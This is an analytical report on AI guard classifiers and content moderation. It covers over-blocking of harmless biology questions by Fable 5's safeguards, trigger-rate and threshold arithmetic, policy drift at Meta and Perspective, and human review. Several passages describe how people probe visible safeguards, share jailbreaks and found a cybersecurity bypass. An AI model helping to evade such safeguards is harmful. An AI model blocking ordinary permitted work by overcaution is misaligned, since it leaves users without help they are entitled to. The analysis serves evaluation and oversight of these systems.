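Anthropic also needed the margin to withstand probing, since users can see when a visible safeguard triggers and adjust their prompts. According to a company statement quoted in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, it had first hidden its limits on AI development work partly because hidden safeguards can be narrower.

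The margin was widest in biology and chemistry, where Fable 5 at first sent most requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch, although Fable 5 soon began answering it normally.

A small anonymous test from June 2026, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard benchmark. Fable 5's classifiers blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. They also blocked 11 of 15 in virology, 9 of 15 in college chemistry and 8 of 15 in college medicine, but none of the 60 in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

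The test's headline finding is that more questions were blocked in school biology than in virology, but a difference of four questions out of fifteen could easily be chance. The four life-science and chemistry subjects had 43 blocks and the other four subjects had none, a difference too large to be chance.

Most of these blocks were intended, since Anthropic had said it would divert most biology requests. Whether they count as false positives depends on the definition. *Redeploying Fable 5* uses the term for harmless requests in the safety margin. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, Fable 5.1, defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". It reports a wider safety margin for cybersecurity and fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both statements can be true under that definition, but a company that deliberately blocked thousands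 of harmless requests could also truthfully report no false positives. The broader definition is more informative for users.

### What the trigger rates count

People cite two trigger rates for Anthropic's classifiers, one of under 5% and one of 0.05%, but these are for different systems and measure different things. The table also includes an older figure that people often compare with them.

| Figure | What it counts | System |
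|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Sessions in which a safeguard triggers at least once | Fable 5 at launch, June 2026, covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities |
| 0.05% | Individual queries refused | Classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, tested with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 |
| 0.38 percentage points | Increase in refusals across 5,000 sampled conversations | The first Constitutional Classifiers, published in January 2025 |

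The first figure comes from Anthropic's launch announcement, which also reports that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. The second comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* and describes a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored real traffic but their verdicts had no effect.

Counting by session gives a higher rate than counting by query, because a single trigger marks the whole session. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of triggering, about 1% of sessions with 20 queries would contain a trigger, and sessions would need roughly 100 queries for that share to reach 5%. Fable 5's higher rate probably also reflects its wider coverage and larger safety margin, but separating these effects would require knowing how long a typical session is.

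These figures all include correct blocks, so none of them is a false-positive rate. But a trigger rate still limits precision when dangerous queries are rare. At 0.05%, the system refuses 50 of every 100,000 queries. If one query in 100,000 really sought help with such a weapon, at most one of those 50 refusals would be correct, a precision of 2%. For 90% precision, at least 45 of every 100,000 queries would have to be dangerous, which seems implausible for ordinary customers.

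*Constitutional Classifiers++* presents the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as a large improvement on the first system. The comparison is shaky because one figure is for conversations and the other for queries, and because Anthropic noted that the original increase was not statistically significant.

The newer paper also includes a fairer comparison, in which the previous generation refused 0.073% of production traffic and the final system refused about a third less. Two intermediate designs refused even fewer queries (0.038% and 0.036%), but the final system was cheaper to run and harder to break. People paid to attack it found 0.005 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with about 0.019 for the previous generation and 0.009 for the intermediate designs.

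Averages over all traffic are also a poor measure of how often classifiers flag scientists' harmless requests. In the same paper, the probe that screens every exchange flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did.

The false-positive figures discussed so far for other developers' guard classifiers come mainly from benchmarks. In the comparison by Ovalle and colleagues, Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests when false positives were limited to 5%. At those error rates, if 1% of requests were harmful, about 14% of flags would be correct. If 1 in 100,000 were harmful, only about one flag in 6,400 would be correct. The 5% limit makes models easy to compare and isn't a recommended setting. A classifier for rare harms would need a far stricter limit. Anthropic's researchers calibrated their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, which is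 one-fiftieth of the 5% limit.

### Setting a threshold by expected cost

Low precision doesn't settle whether a classifier is worth running, because the two kinds of mistake can have very different costs. Suppose a classifier estimates that a request has probability p of breaking the rule. Allowing it has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a wrong block. The second is lower, so that blocking is the better choice, when:

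p > cost of a wrong block ÷ (cost of a wrong block + cost of a miss)

If leaving up an insult is as bad as deleting a legitimate comment, a platform should delete comments that are more likely than not to be insults. If a wrong deletion is four times as bad as leaving up an insult, the threshold rises from 50% to 80%. If a request seeks help with a weapon, wrongly allowing it might be 10,000 times as bad as wrongly blocking it. The threshold then falls to about 0.01%, so the system should block a request even if about 9,999 out of 10,000 like it are harmless.

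The same reasoning applies to a classifier as a whole. In the example with a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the classifier made about 111 wrong blocks for every correct one. If each wrong block wastes ten minutes of someone's time, stopping one violation wastes about 18 hours of other people's time. That is an absurd amount of time to lose to remove an insult, but very little to deny a capable group real help with a biological weapon. Meta and Anthropic could therefore have moved their thresholds in opposite directions and both been right.

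The rule is hard to apply literally because it needs well-calibrated probabilities, which guard classifiers don't provide even for common harms. Developers can instead set a limit on refusals and then measure how much protection the classifier provides within it, as Anthropic's researchers did with their 0.1% limit. This is practical, but choosing the limit still requires a judgement, usually unstated, about how bad a wrong block is compared with a missed harm.

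The harm from a miss also depends on what the answer adds. If a user could get the same information from a search engine or another chatbot, blocking the answer prevents little harm. Anthropic accepts this in principle and justifies its safeguards by "uplift", the help that people could not get elsewhere. Even for a dangerous request, the expected harm from answering is low if the user already has the information or lacks the means to act on it.

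### Whether catastrophic stakes justify any amount of blocking

Anthropic said it had blocked almost all biology queries at launch because misuse in such a field "could potentially be catastrophic". This argument has no natural stopping point. Suppose an engineered pandemic would cost $10 trillion, and answering one biology question in a billion would turn a failed attempt into a successful one. Answering a question then has an expected cost of $10,000, which outweighs the inconvenience of almost any refusal. The same reasoning would justify blocking chemistry, then statistics, and eventually withdrawing the model. No one has good data on such events, so a developer can choose a probability that gives the answer it wants.

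A better calculation would estimate how much additional harm each widening of the margin prevents. The requests closest to the dangerous ones may include many disguised attempts, so blocking them could prevent a good deal of harm. Blocking a school question about giraffes, which the fallback model answers anyway, has essentially no effect on the probability of a catastrophe, so it prevents essentially no harm, however large the catastrophe would be.

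Anthropic has a reasonable reply for borderline requests, which is that skilled attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and some ordinary research looks dangerous. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from components of snake venom. So looking innocent is weak evidence that a request about virology or toxicology is safe. This supports a wide margin around those fields, but not one that includes most of school biology.

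Anthropic's stronger defence is that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it improved the classifiers. The broad block left biologists with a model they already had and let everyone else use Fable 5 sooner. That is a good argument for a temporary margin, but it weakens the longer the margin lasts. Anthropic did later retrain the biology classifier, which cut fallbacks in that field by about 85% in its own tests, but in the autumn of 2026 it still did not recommend Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research or drug development.

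The blocked work can also have high stakes. Anthropic considers biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good, so weighing a catastrophe only against users' frustration leaves out the treatments that arrive later. Those losses are as hard to estimate as the catastrophe, and no one will be able to trace a delayed drug to a particular block.

Developers may not weigh these harms evenly, because some affect them much more directly than others. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. The US government responded with export controls. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone for almost three weeks.

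Anthropic found in tests that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that even Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration. The company still trained a new classifier to block the technique, although the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. By Anthropic's account, the miss gave attackers nothing new, yet it had led to the shutdown of the company's best model, while the extra wrong blocks mainly affected programmers. With incentives like these, a developer may well choose a lower threshold than it would if it gave equal weight to everyone's losses.

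### For whom fallback is not cheap

Fallback to a weaker model makes over-blocking easier to defend, because the user still gets an answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a test by the company Vals AI on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when the weaker Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and 55.56% when blocks counted as failures. On these self-contained exam questions, fallback recovered most of the score lost to blocking.

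The test also shows how uneven the burden is. Counting blocks as failures lowered the score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Judging by that index, the classifiers hardly mattered, but a company doing chemistry would find them hard to work with.

Fallback may do more harm on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of extended work by AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of switching. But a weaker model that takes over halfway through an analysis has to continue work it might not have been able to start, and Anthropic chose Fable 5's fallback model for biology because that model is less capable in the field.

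When a request is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, they switch to a weaker model automatically. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that developers using the programming interface must request this fallback on each call, or a blocked request returns a plain refusal. A developer can set it up correctly for ordinary messages but forget to do so for the retry button. Sending the same request again doesn't help, because the flagged text is still in the conversation and triggers another block. In a system with several agents, only the blocked agent moves to the weaker model, and if its calls lack the setting, it gets a refusal instead. Users may see only that the product has stopped working.

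A wrong block can also cost money. At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that its classifiers blocked before any output. By September 2026, it was charging for such blocks when they involved biology, AI development or attempts to copy the model, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Anthropic credits part of the cost of switching to another model, but a biologist whose harmless request is switched can still pay for both the blocked request and the answer. Anthropic chose these categories because they had its lowest false-positive rates. If it was using the definition in its system card, the rate for biology would not count harmless requests that Anthropic intended to block.

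Professionals can sometimes avoid the blocks by proving who they are. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes one verification programme for defensive cybersecurity and another for life-sciences organisations. A student or independent researcher may have no organisation through which to apply to the second. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic also considers "trust signals" from a user's account. These could spare established customers many wrong blocks, but a newcomer with the same harmless question might still get the weaker model.

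## When the rules, the model or the language change

A threshold that suits this month's traffic may not suit next month's. Suppose a guard classifier flags 1,000 requests in May and 1,500 in June. The company may have widened its written policy, or retrained the classifier under the same policy. Or it may have changed nothing, and users may have started asking for different things or using different words. Each of these is a source of policy drift, a change over time in what a system enforces. The number of flags alone isn't enough to identify which one caused the increase.

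One way to tell them apart is to check an old request again.

| What changed | What happens to a request from last year | Who can notice |
|---|---|---|
| The written policy | Its correct label may change | Anyone who can compare the old and new rules |
| The classifier | Its correct label stays the same, but its score may change | Anyone who kept the old score and can run the text again |
| Language or conduct | Its label and score both stay the same | Only someone who labels recent text |

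### Meta's new rules on hate

On 7 January 2025, Meta replaced its hate-speech rules with looser rules on "hateful conduct". Meta's *Hateful Conduct* shows the edits line by line. Users may now call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, and may argue for limiting military, police and teaching jobs by gender. Meta deleted its bans on describing women as household objects and on comparing groups to filth. It also dropped its ban on blaming a group for the coronavirus, a rule it had needed only because of the pandemic. Meta broadened a few prohibitions, and the rules now explicitly ban arguing for a group's incarceration.

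Outsiders could follow these changes because Meta publishes its rules. Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, used an archive of successive versions to list what users could now post. The list contains mistakes even though the old and new rules were both available. It includes comparing Black people to farm equipment, but Meta had only moved that ban to another paragraph. It also includes calling people criminals, although Meta still bans calling a group murderers or terrorists.

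The public text is also only a summary. Moderators work from far more detailed rules that Meta usually keeps secret, as The Independent pointed out at the time. Outsiders can therefore see that a rule has changed without knowing exactly what moderators now do.

After a rule change, moderators also have to decide which version applies to an old post. In decisions published after the rewrite, the Oversight Board considered both the rules in force at the time of posting and the new ones, and found the same outcome under either. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Board also complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". A chatbot company seldom has to judge an old answer again, but if it reviews whole accounts, it has to decide whether to count flags from before it narrowed a rule.

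The effect of Meta's new rules is hard to isolate. In the first quarter of 2025, Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, its lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) explains that the company also switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. Users' conduct changed too, with a spike in bullying posts in March.

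The definition of a mistake changed as well. Meta makes a mistake when it acts on a post that doesn't break its rules. It estimated that one or two in ten of its removals in December 2024 were mistakes, and reported that it had halved mistakes in the US by the end of March. But the rules changed in between, so removing a post that called gay people mentally ill was correct in December but counted as a mistake by March. Prevalence, the share of views that go to posts that break the rules, is also hard to compare, since it could stay stable under narrower rules while views of posts that broke the old rules rose. Meta could measure the effect of the rule change by having reviewers label the same sample of posts under both sets of rules.

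### Labels made under old rules

A classifier trained before January 2025 learned from labels that reviewers made under Meta's old rules. Some of those labels are now wrong, although the reviewers made no error, and others have become unclear. For example, the old rules explicitly banned saying "I don't like" a protected group. The new list of banned expressions leaves this out, but the introduction still says that Meta removes "expressions of contempt or disgust". Someone relabelling such a post would need the internal guidance.

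Meta also changed its rules often before January 2025. It lists 25 dated versions between May 2018 and February 2024, about one every three months. A training set that reviewers built up over those years mixes labels made under many versions. In *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify call relabelling old data after a revision "often impractical".

How impractical relabelling is depends on whether the rules are loosened or tightened. Suppose a company has 100,000 labelled posts, of which 5,000 broke the old rules. If it only loosens the rules, the other 95,000 are still harmless, and reviewers need to reread at most 5,000. If it tightens them, reviewers have to look for the newly banned posts among the 95,000. Recording which clause each post broke, and in which version of the rules, would reduce the work after a loosening but wouldn't help much after a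 tightening.

One alternative is to keep the labels outside the model. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that compares each new post with a library of 40,000 labelled cases. It retrieves the 16 most similar, and each one that is similar enough counts as a vote for its label. If none is similar enough, the post goes to a person. When the policy changes, staff still have to relabel the affected cases, but they don't have to change the model. The test set contains 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, and one policy change gave 10,000 of them a different label. That 20% isn't typical of policy changes, because the researchers built the set to test adaptation, but it shows how much of a dataset one revision can make obsolete.

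Another option is a classifier that reads the policy each time it judges a text. *CoPE* (2025) presents a small model trained on contradictory examples, so that it has to follow the policy it is given instead of memorising one. The paper argues that policy changes have historically outpaced classifier updates but no longer need to. Editing a document is faster than collecting new labels, but Neumann and colleagues note that people still have to write, evaluate and try out the new prompt before deployment.

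Prompts also make rule changes harder to distinguish from model changes. Palla and colleagues cite research in which language models responded differently after someone replaced paragraphs with bullet points or altered the punctuation. An employee who reformats a policy may therefore change what the classifier blocks without changing any rule. If nobody logs the edit, an auditor won't be able to find the cause of the change.

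### Perspective's silent retraining

Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity stayed the same for years while the model behind Perspective changed. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring old text from RealToxicityPrompts, which contains about 100,000 sentences from the web. Its creators had used Perspective's scores to pick 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, then split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers give a language model the prompt and measure how toxic the model's own continuation is.

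The original scores date from before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same text again in February 2023, about 10,000 prompts had moved from toxic (a score above 0.5) to non-toxic, and 232 had moved the other way. The paper reports a net fall of 49% in toxic prompts, although its own counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%. The number of whole sentences scoring at least 0.75 fell from 25,000 to 5,228, so a website that hid everything at or above that score would have hidden about a fifth as many of these sentences as before.

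Many of the changes look like improvements. The score for a sentence identifying Semen Padang as an Indonesian football club fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one describing arthropods as invertebrates fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Some inventive swearing that the old version had passed now scored high. These are the most extreme examples, so they don't prove that the new version was better overall, but they are a reason not to treat the drop in toxic prompts as a loss of accuracy. The problem was that users didn't know about the change and Jigsaw offered no way to call the old version.

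This matters most when people compare scores from different dates. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford University, ranked 37 language models by how often they produced toxic text, but it scored each model's output only once, when it added the model. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs in April 2023, when HELM was about six months old. The toxic share changed for 13 models and the rank changed for 24, because a model also drops in rank when another overtakes it. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, rose from 35th place to 23rd because the toxic share of the same text fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

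Research on reducing toxicity had the same problem. The paper introducing a method called UDDIA compared it with older methods using their published scores. Within months of publication, the same UDDIA outputs had an average worst-case toxicity of 23.6%, down from 33.2%. When all the methods were scored with one version of the scoring tool, UDDIA compared less well with the older methods than its paper had suggested.

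Rescoring the continuations but keeping the prompts' 2020 labels causes a subtler error. Benchmarks report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and under the old labels the "toxic" group includes thousands of prompts that the new version scores as mild. Mild prompts tend to get mild continuations, so the language model looks safer than it would if the prompts had been rescored too.

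Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but warned that it couldn't announce them all. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained UDDIA's change. They could discover the drift only because other researchers had published their models' outputs. Once Perspective closes at the end of 2026, nobody will be able to repeat such a test, so Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million texts as a fixed baseline.

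### New words and new conduct

Hartmann and colleagues accept that Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, because slurs and coded language keep changing. A classifier that isn't retrained becomes less accurate as the language people use diverges from its training data.

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of hateful posts. Then a new code word spreads until it appears in 30% of them, and the classifier catches only 10% of those. Its overall detection rate falls to 66% (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10%), but it still catches 90% of the hateful posts in last year's test set. It also flags fewer posts on the platform, which managers could easily mistake for a decline in hate.

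Harmless language also changes. In 2020 Perspective gave "Are you developing an IoT product" a toxicity score of 0.78, but by 2023 the score was 0.02. IoT stands for "internet of things", and the older model's training data probably contained too few harmless uses of the abbreviation.

Language models have broader vocabularies than Perspective did, but they also learn from past text. Neumann and colleagues argue that the models' decisions are based on "a warped mirror of past language", though they do not measure this. A large model may well guess the meaning of a new code word from its context, but it is less likely to when the term is chosen to sound innocent, as with the Ethiopian insult "daytime hyena".

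The tactics people use to get past guard classifiers may change faster than their vocabulary. People looking for jailbreaks try one prompt after another until something works, then share it. Members of a group targeted on social media often recognise a new insult before the platform's company does, but in a private chat with a language model, usually only the attacker knows that a new trick has worked.

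### Two updates to Claude's guard layer

The cybersecurity update of June 2026 responded to a change in conduct, a bypass that Amazon researchers had found in Fable 5. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block it and mentions no change to the written rules in its account of that work. Anthropic says the new version blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

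Anthropic gave no figure for those extra flags. The 99% covers only the technique in the report, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles variations on it. A programmer whose debugging session suddenly switched to a weaker model could at least find out why, whereas Perspective's users had no such explanation.

For the August update to its biology classifier, Anthropic first spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to exempt harmless uses in more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. This method largely avoids the problem of outdated labels, because a company can generate new examples whenever the rules change. Anthropic reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests, with most of the benefit going to everyday health questions, education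 and clinical work.

The number of fallbacks would fall if the classifier got better at recognising harmless questions or if it missed more dangerous ones. Anthropic says it verified that the new version would "generally trigger" on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends, but it published neither a miss rate nor a description of the test set. The 85% figure is good evidence that biology users will see fewer interruptions, but it doesn't measure how much protection remains.

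The figure also combines the effects of two changes. Some requests now get through because the new rules allow them, and others because the retrained classifier is better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. To separate these effects, Anthropic could label the same requests under both constitutions. Changed verdicts on requests whose correct label stayed the same would be due to the classifier, and the rest to the new rules.

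### Comparing two versions on the same items

Software developers use regression tests to check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. For a classifier, this means keeping a fixed set of labelled texts and running every new version on it. A company might use 1,000 requests, 100 of which break its rules.

| | Both versions flag | Only the old version flags | Only the new version flags | Neither flags | Total |
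|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 78 | 7 | 12 | 3 | 100 |
| Harmless | 20 | 16 | 34 | 830 | 900 |

The old version caught 85 of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 36 harmless ones. The new version catches 90 and wrongly flags 54. It also misses seven harmful requests that the old version caught, which can't be seen from the totals. The company should read those seven before releasing the update, because they might all involve the same kind of attack.

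The two middle columns also help show whether a difference is due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, each request on which they disagree would be like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as the 12 to 7 on harmful requests would then occur about 36% of the time, and one at least as uneven as the 34 to 16 on harmless requests only about 1.5% of the time. The company can therefore be fairly confident that the update causes more wrong flags, but not that it catches more harm.

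Pozzobon and colleagues recommend something similar for benchmarks such as HELM. Whoever runs the benchmark should rescore a small control set each time they add a model. If the control scores have changed, they should rescore all the earlier models, and mark or remove any they can't rescore.

A fixed test set cannot reveal a change in users' language, so the company also has to add recent examples and report results on the old and new parts separately. It should keep some items private too, because if the whole set gets into the training data, a new version may do well simply by having seen the answers.

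Regression tests show the company what changed. Its customers also need version pinning, which lets them keep using one named version until they choose to move. Developers using OpenAI's moderation endpoint can request "omni-moderation-latest", an alias for a model that OpenAI plans to upgrade continuously. OpenAI warns that rules based on the model's scores may need recalibration as a result. Its *omni-moderation* page also lists a dated version, from September 2024, that developers can lock in, although Hartmann and colleagues criticise the endpoint for offering only the alias.

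That 2024 version replaced a model whose scores meant something different. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* says the company added categories and calibrated the scores to reflect the probability of a violation. A developer who kept an old threshold of 0.6 would have enforced a different rule. With a pinned version, the developer could have run both models on their own conversations and chosen a new threshold before switching.

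Customers can learn from a changelog, a dated list of changes, when such a test is needed. The most useful entries would also include whether the company changed the rules, the model or the threshold, and the results on the regression set. EleutherAI's evaluation software, which Hartmann and colleagues offer as an example, gives each test a version number that contributors raise whenever a change would affect the results. Researchers who use a service without version numbers can at least record the date on which they scored each text.

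### Whether disclosure helps attackers

One objection is that all this also helps people who want to evade the filter. They can probe a pinned version without it changing, and they can learn from a detailed changelog which tricks have stopped working. Neumann and colleagues note that some volunteer moderators may not want to disclose their AI prompts, for fear of "easier circumvention". Anthropic initially hid its limits on AI development work for a similar reason, but it later told Fortune that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

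The objection to pinning is correct when the person choosing the version is also the person the classifier is supposed to stop. A user who could pin Fable 5's guard layer to its early June version could keep using the bypass that Anthropic has since closed. The objection doesn't apply to a news site that uses a moderation service to check its readers' comments, because the readers don't choose the version. Researchers who need to repeat a measurement can also use an old version safely if it no longer protects anything. So pinning makes sense for moderation services and research tools, but a chatbot company shouldn't offer it to users for the classifiers that guard its own model.

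The objection that changelogs help attackers is weaker. Attackers have good reason to keep resending old prompts, and can detect an update that way. Ordinary customers who don't run daily tests may learn of a change only when their product breaks. Withholding an update's date, subject and effect on harmless requests therefore harms honest users more than it hinders attackers. The objection is stronger for test prompts and precise descriptions of what the classifier still misses, which would save an attacker real work.

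Companies can give those details to a trusted tester instead. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June update. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Without figures, the public can't tell from that verdict whether the new version was better than the old one or how many more harmless requests it blocked. The testers could have published the change in both error rates without revealing any prompts.

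## Human review behind the classifier

Someone has to read a text to find out whether a classifier judged it correctly. On social-media platforms, paid reviewers do most of this reading. They decide doubtful cases, hear appeals, label training examples and pass on threats that may need to go to the police. Chatbot companies need people for the same work, but users expect an answer within seconds, so reviewers mostly look at accounts and stored conversations afterwards.

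### How Meta orders its review queue

In December 2021, about 15,000 reviewers checked more than 2 million items a day for Meta, according to *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022). If users shared two billion items a day, reviewers would have checked about one in a thousand.

Reviewers once spent most of their time on posts that users had reported, and Meta says many of those were mild or clearly harmless. Software now picks out the most urgent items and, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022), sends them to people with the right language and expertise. Avadhanula and colleagues give the formula for what Meta gains by removing a post:

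integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

Suppose the constant is 1,000. A nude photo with a severity of 1 and 50,000 expected views scores 51,000. A terrorist threat with a severity of 100 and 20 expected views scores 102,000, so it ranks higher. Without the constant, the threat would score 2,000 and rank below the photo. Meta gives priority to posts whose value is changing fastest, so a post that is starting to spread moves up. A private chat has an audience of one, so a chatbot company using this formula would rank conversations almost entirely by severity.

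Meta learns how serious an item is only when a reviewer reads it. If reviewers saw only the items with the worst predicted scores, Meta would seldom discover that its models were underrating a new kind of abuse. The ranking system therefore also gives priority to items whose severity is uncertain. In a trial in August 2021, the system raised the total integrity value of reviewed content by 13% with no extra reviewers. The confidence interval ran from 0.9% to 25.2%, so the true gain may have been small. Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that the old system would have needed another 780,000 hours of reviewers' time a year to match it.

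Some posts never reach a reviewer even after Meta's systems have selected them for review. In an Oversight Board case listed in CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, Meta removed a news outlet's post and sent it for another review, but nobody reviewed it, partly "due to the capacity allocated to the market". *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) models this kind of arrangement, in which software classifies each post and then decides whether to add it to a queue for human review. When the queue is too long, the software's classification is final.

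### YouTube without most of its reviewers

When the pandemic kept YouTube's reviewers at home in 2020, the company let software remove videos that nobody had reviewed, rather than limit enforcement to what the remaining staff could check. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* explains that the company made this choice knowing that some harmless videos would come down. April to June was the first full quarter under this arrangement.

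The table compares it with the previous quarter. The removal figures come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and the appeal and reinstatement figures come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. Both outlets reported YouTube's own data.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
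| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Appeals rose by 159,000 and reinstatements by 120,000. Assuming the first quarter's pattern otherwise continued, about three quarters of the additional appeals succeeded. YouTube says its reviewers normally clear millions of flagged videos every quarter, so one would expect more wrong removals without them.

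This wasn't a clean experiment, because YouTube also changed how strict its software was. It accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled. People may also have uploaded different videos during lockdown. YouTube put extra staff on appeals, and they may have corrected mistakes that busier staff would have let stand.

The 1.4% is probably well below the true share of wrong removals, since uploaders appealed only about 3% of removals in either quarter. Many had little reason to appeal. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views. YouTube had also mostly stopped issuing strikes, which are penalties against a channel, for removals that no person had checked. According to YouGov, YouTube later brought human moderators back.

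When a guard layer blocks requests, it always works roughly as YouTube did that spring, with nobody to correct a false flag before it affects the user. Chatbot companies could copy YouTube's policy on strikes. A verdict should have mild consequences if no person has checked it, so a company might block one answer based on the classifier alone but not count that block towards suspending the account.

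### How far to trust a reviewer

Human reviewers also make mistakes, partly because of their working conditions. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, cite research in which moderators often had about 10 to 30 seconds per decision and sometimes made thousands of decisions in a shift. Meta's figures suggest a slower pace of about 133 items a day per reviewer, but that average includes people on leave and, presumably, long videos. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites studies in which heavy workloads impaired moderators' attention and judgement. Moderators may also look so hard for one kind of violation that they become less sensitive to others.

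Even careful reviewers disagree. *Venire* (2024), a study of volunteer-run communities, notes that one person usually makes each decision because moderation teams lack the resources for more. It presents a system that predicts which cases moderators would disagree about, so that a panel can discuss those and individuals can handle the rest. Moderators who tried it resolved difficult cases more confidently, though they could still have been wrong.

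A reviewer who knows that software has flagged a post may also defer to the software, a tendency called automation bias. Suppose reviewers working alone would recognise 80% of a classifier's false flags. If they accept half of its flags without really checking them, they will catch only 40%. Reviewers' decisions then become training data, so the classifier learns from its own mistakes as if they were human judgements.

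*AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) names overreliance on machine judgements as a concern about automated moderation. Outsiders can't easily measure how often reviewers at large platforms defer to the classifier, since only the companies know what its output was. A company could measure this by hiding the output from some reviewers and comparing their decisions with those of reviewers who saw it. One way to address overreliance is to have moderators decide in advance in which situations to trust the model, as in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), so they don't have to guard against deferring to it in each case.

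The work can also harm the people who do it. Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. About 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and 34% had scores associated with clinical depression. An earlier anonymous survey found higher rates, 35% and 48%, but distressed moderators may have been more likely to answer it. This bias is less of a concern in the newer survey because most of the moderators responded, though one company can't represent the whole industry.

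Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored 4.7 points higher on a 40-point scale of distress than those who saw it less than monthly. Those who saw it weekly or monthly scored about the same as the least exposed group. This suggests that companies should avoid giving anyone such material daily, but the survey took place at one point in time, so it can't prove that exposure caused the distress. Moderators who used the company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from witnessing other people's suffering, but not significantly less distress overall.

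Some jobs at AI companies resemble content moderation. *When Testing AI Tests Us* compares moderators with red-teamers, who pose as malicious users to find out what harm an AI system can do. Red-teamers have to produce and document disturbing material repeatedly, often under confidentiality agreements that limit whom they can talk to about it.

### Meta's language-model reviewers

Sparing people this work is a good reason to automate it, and saving money is another. Meta's language models already handle about half of its human review requests, and Meta reportedly wants them to handle 90% of moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* takes that target from a Financial Times report. OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns*, an AI incident database entry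 that collects coverage from 25 June 2026, gives the target as more than 90%. The Financial Times's sources said Meta's main aim was to save billions of dollars to help pay for its AI investments, which Meta denies.

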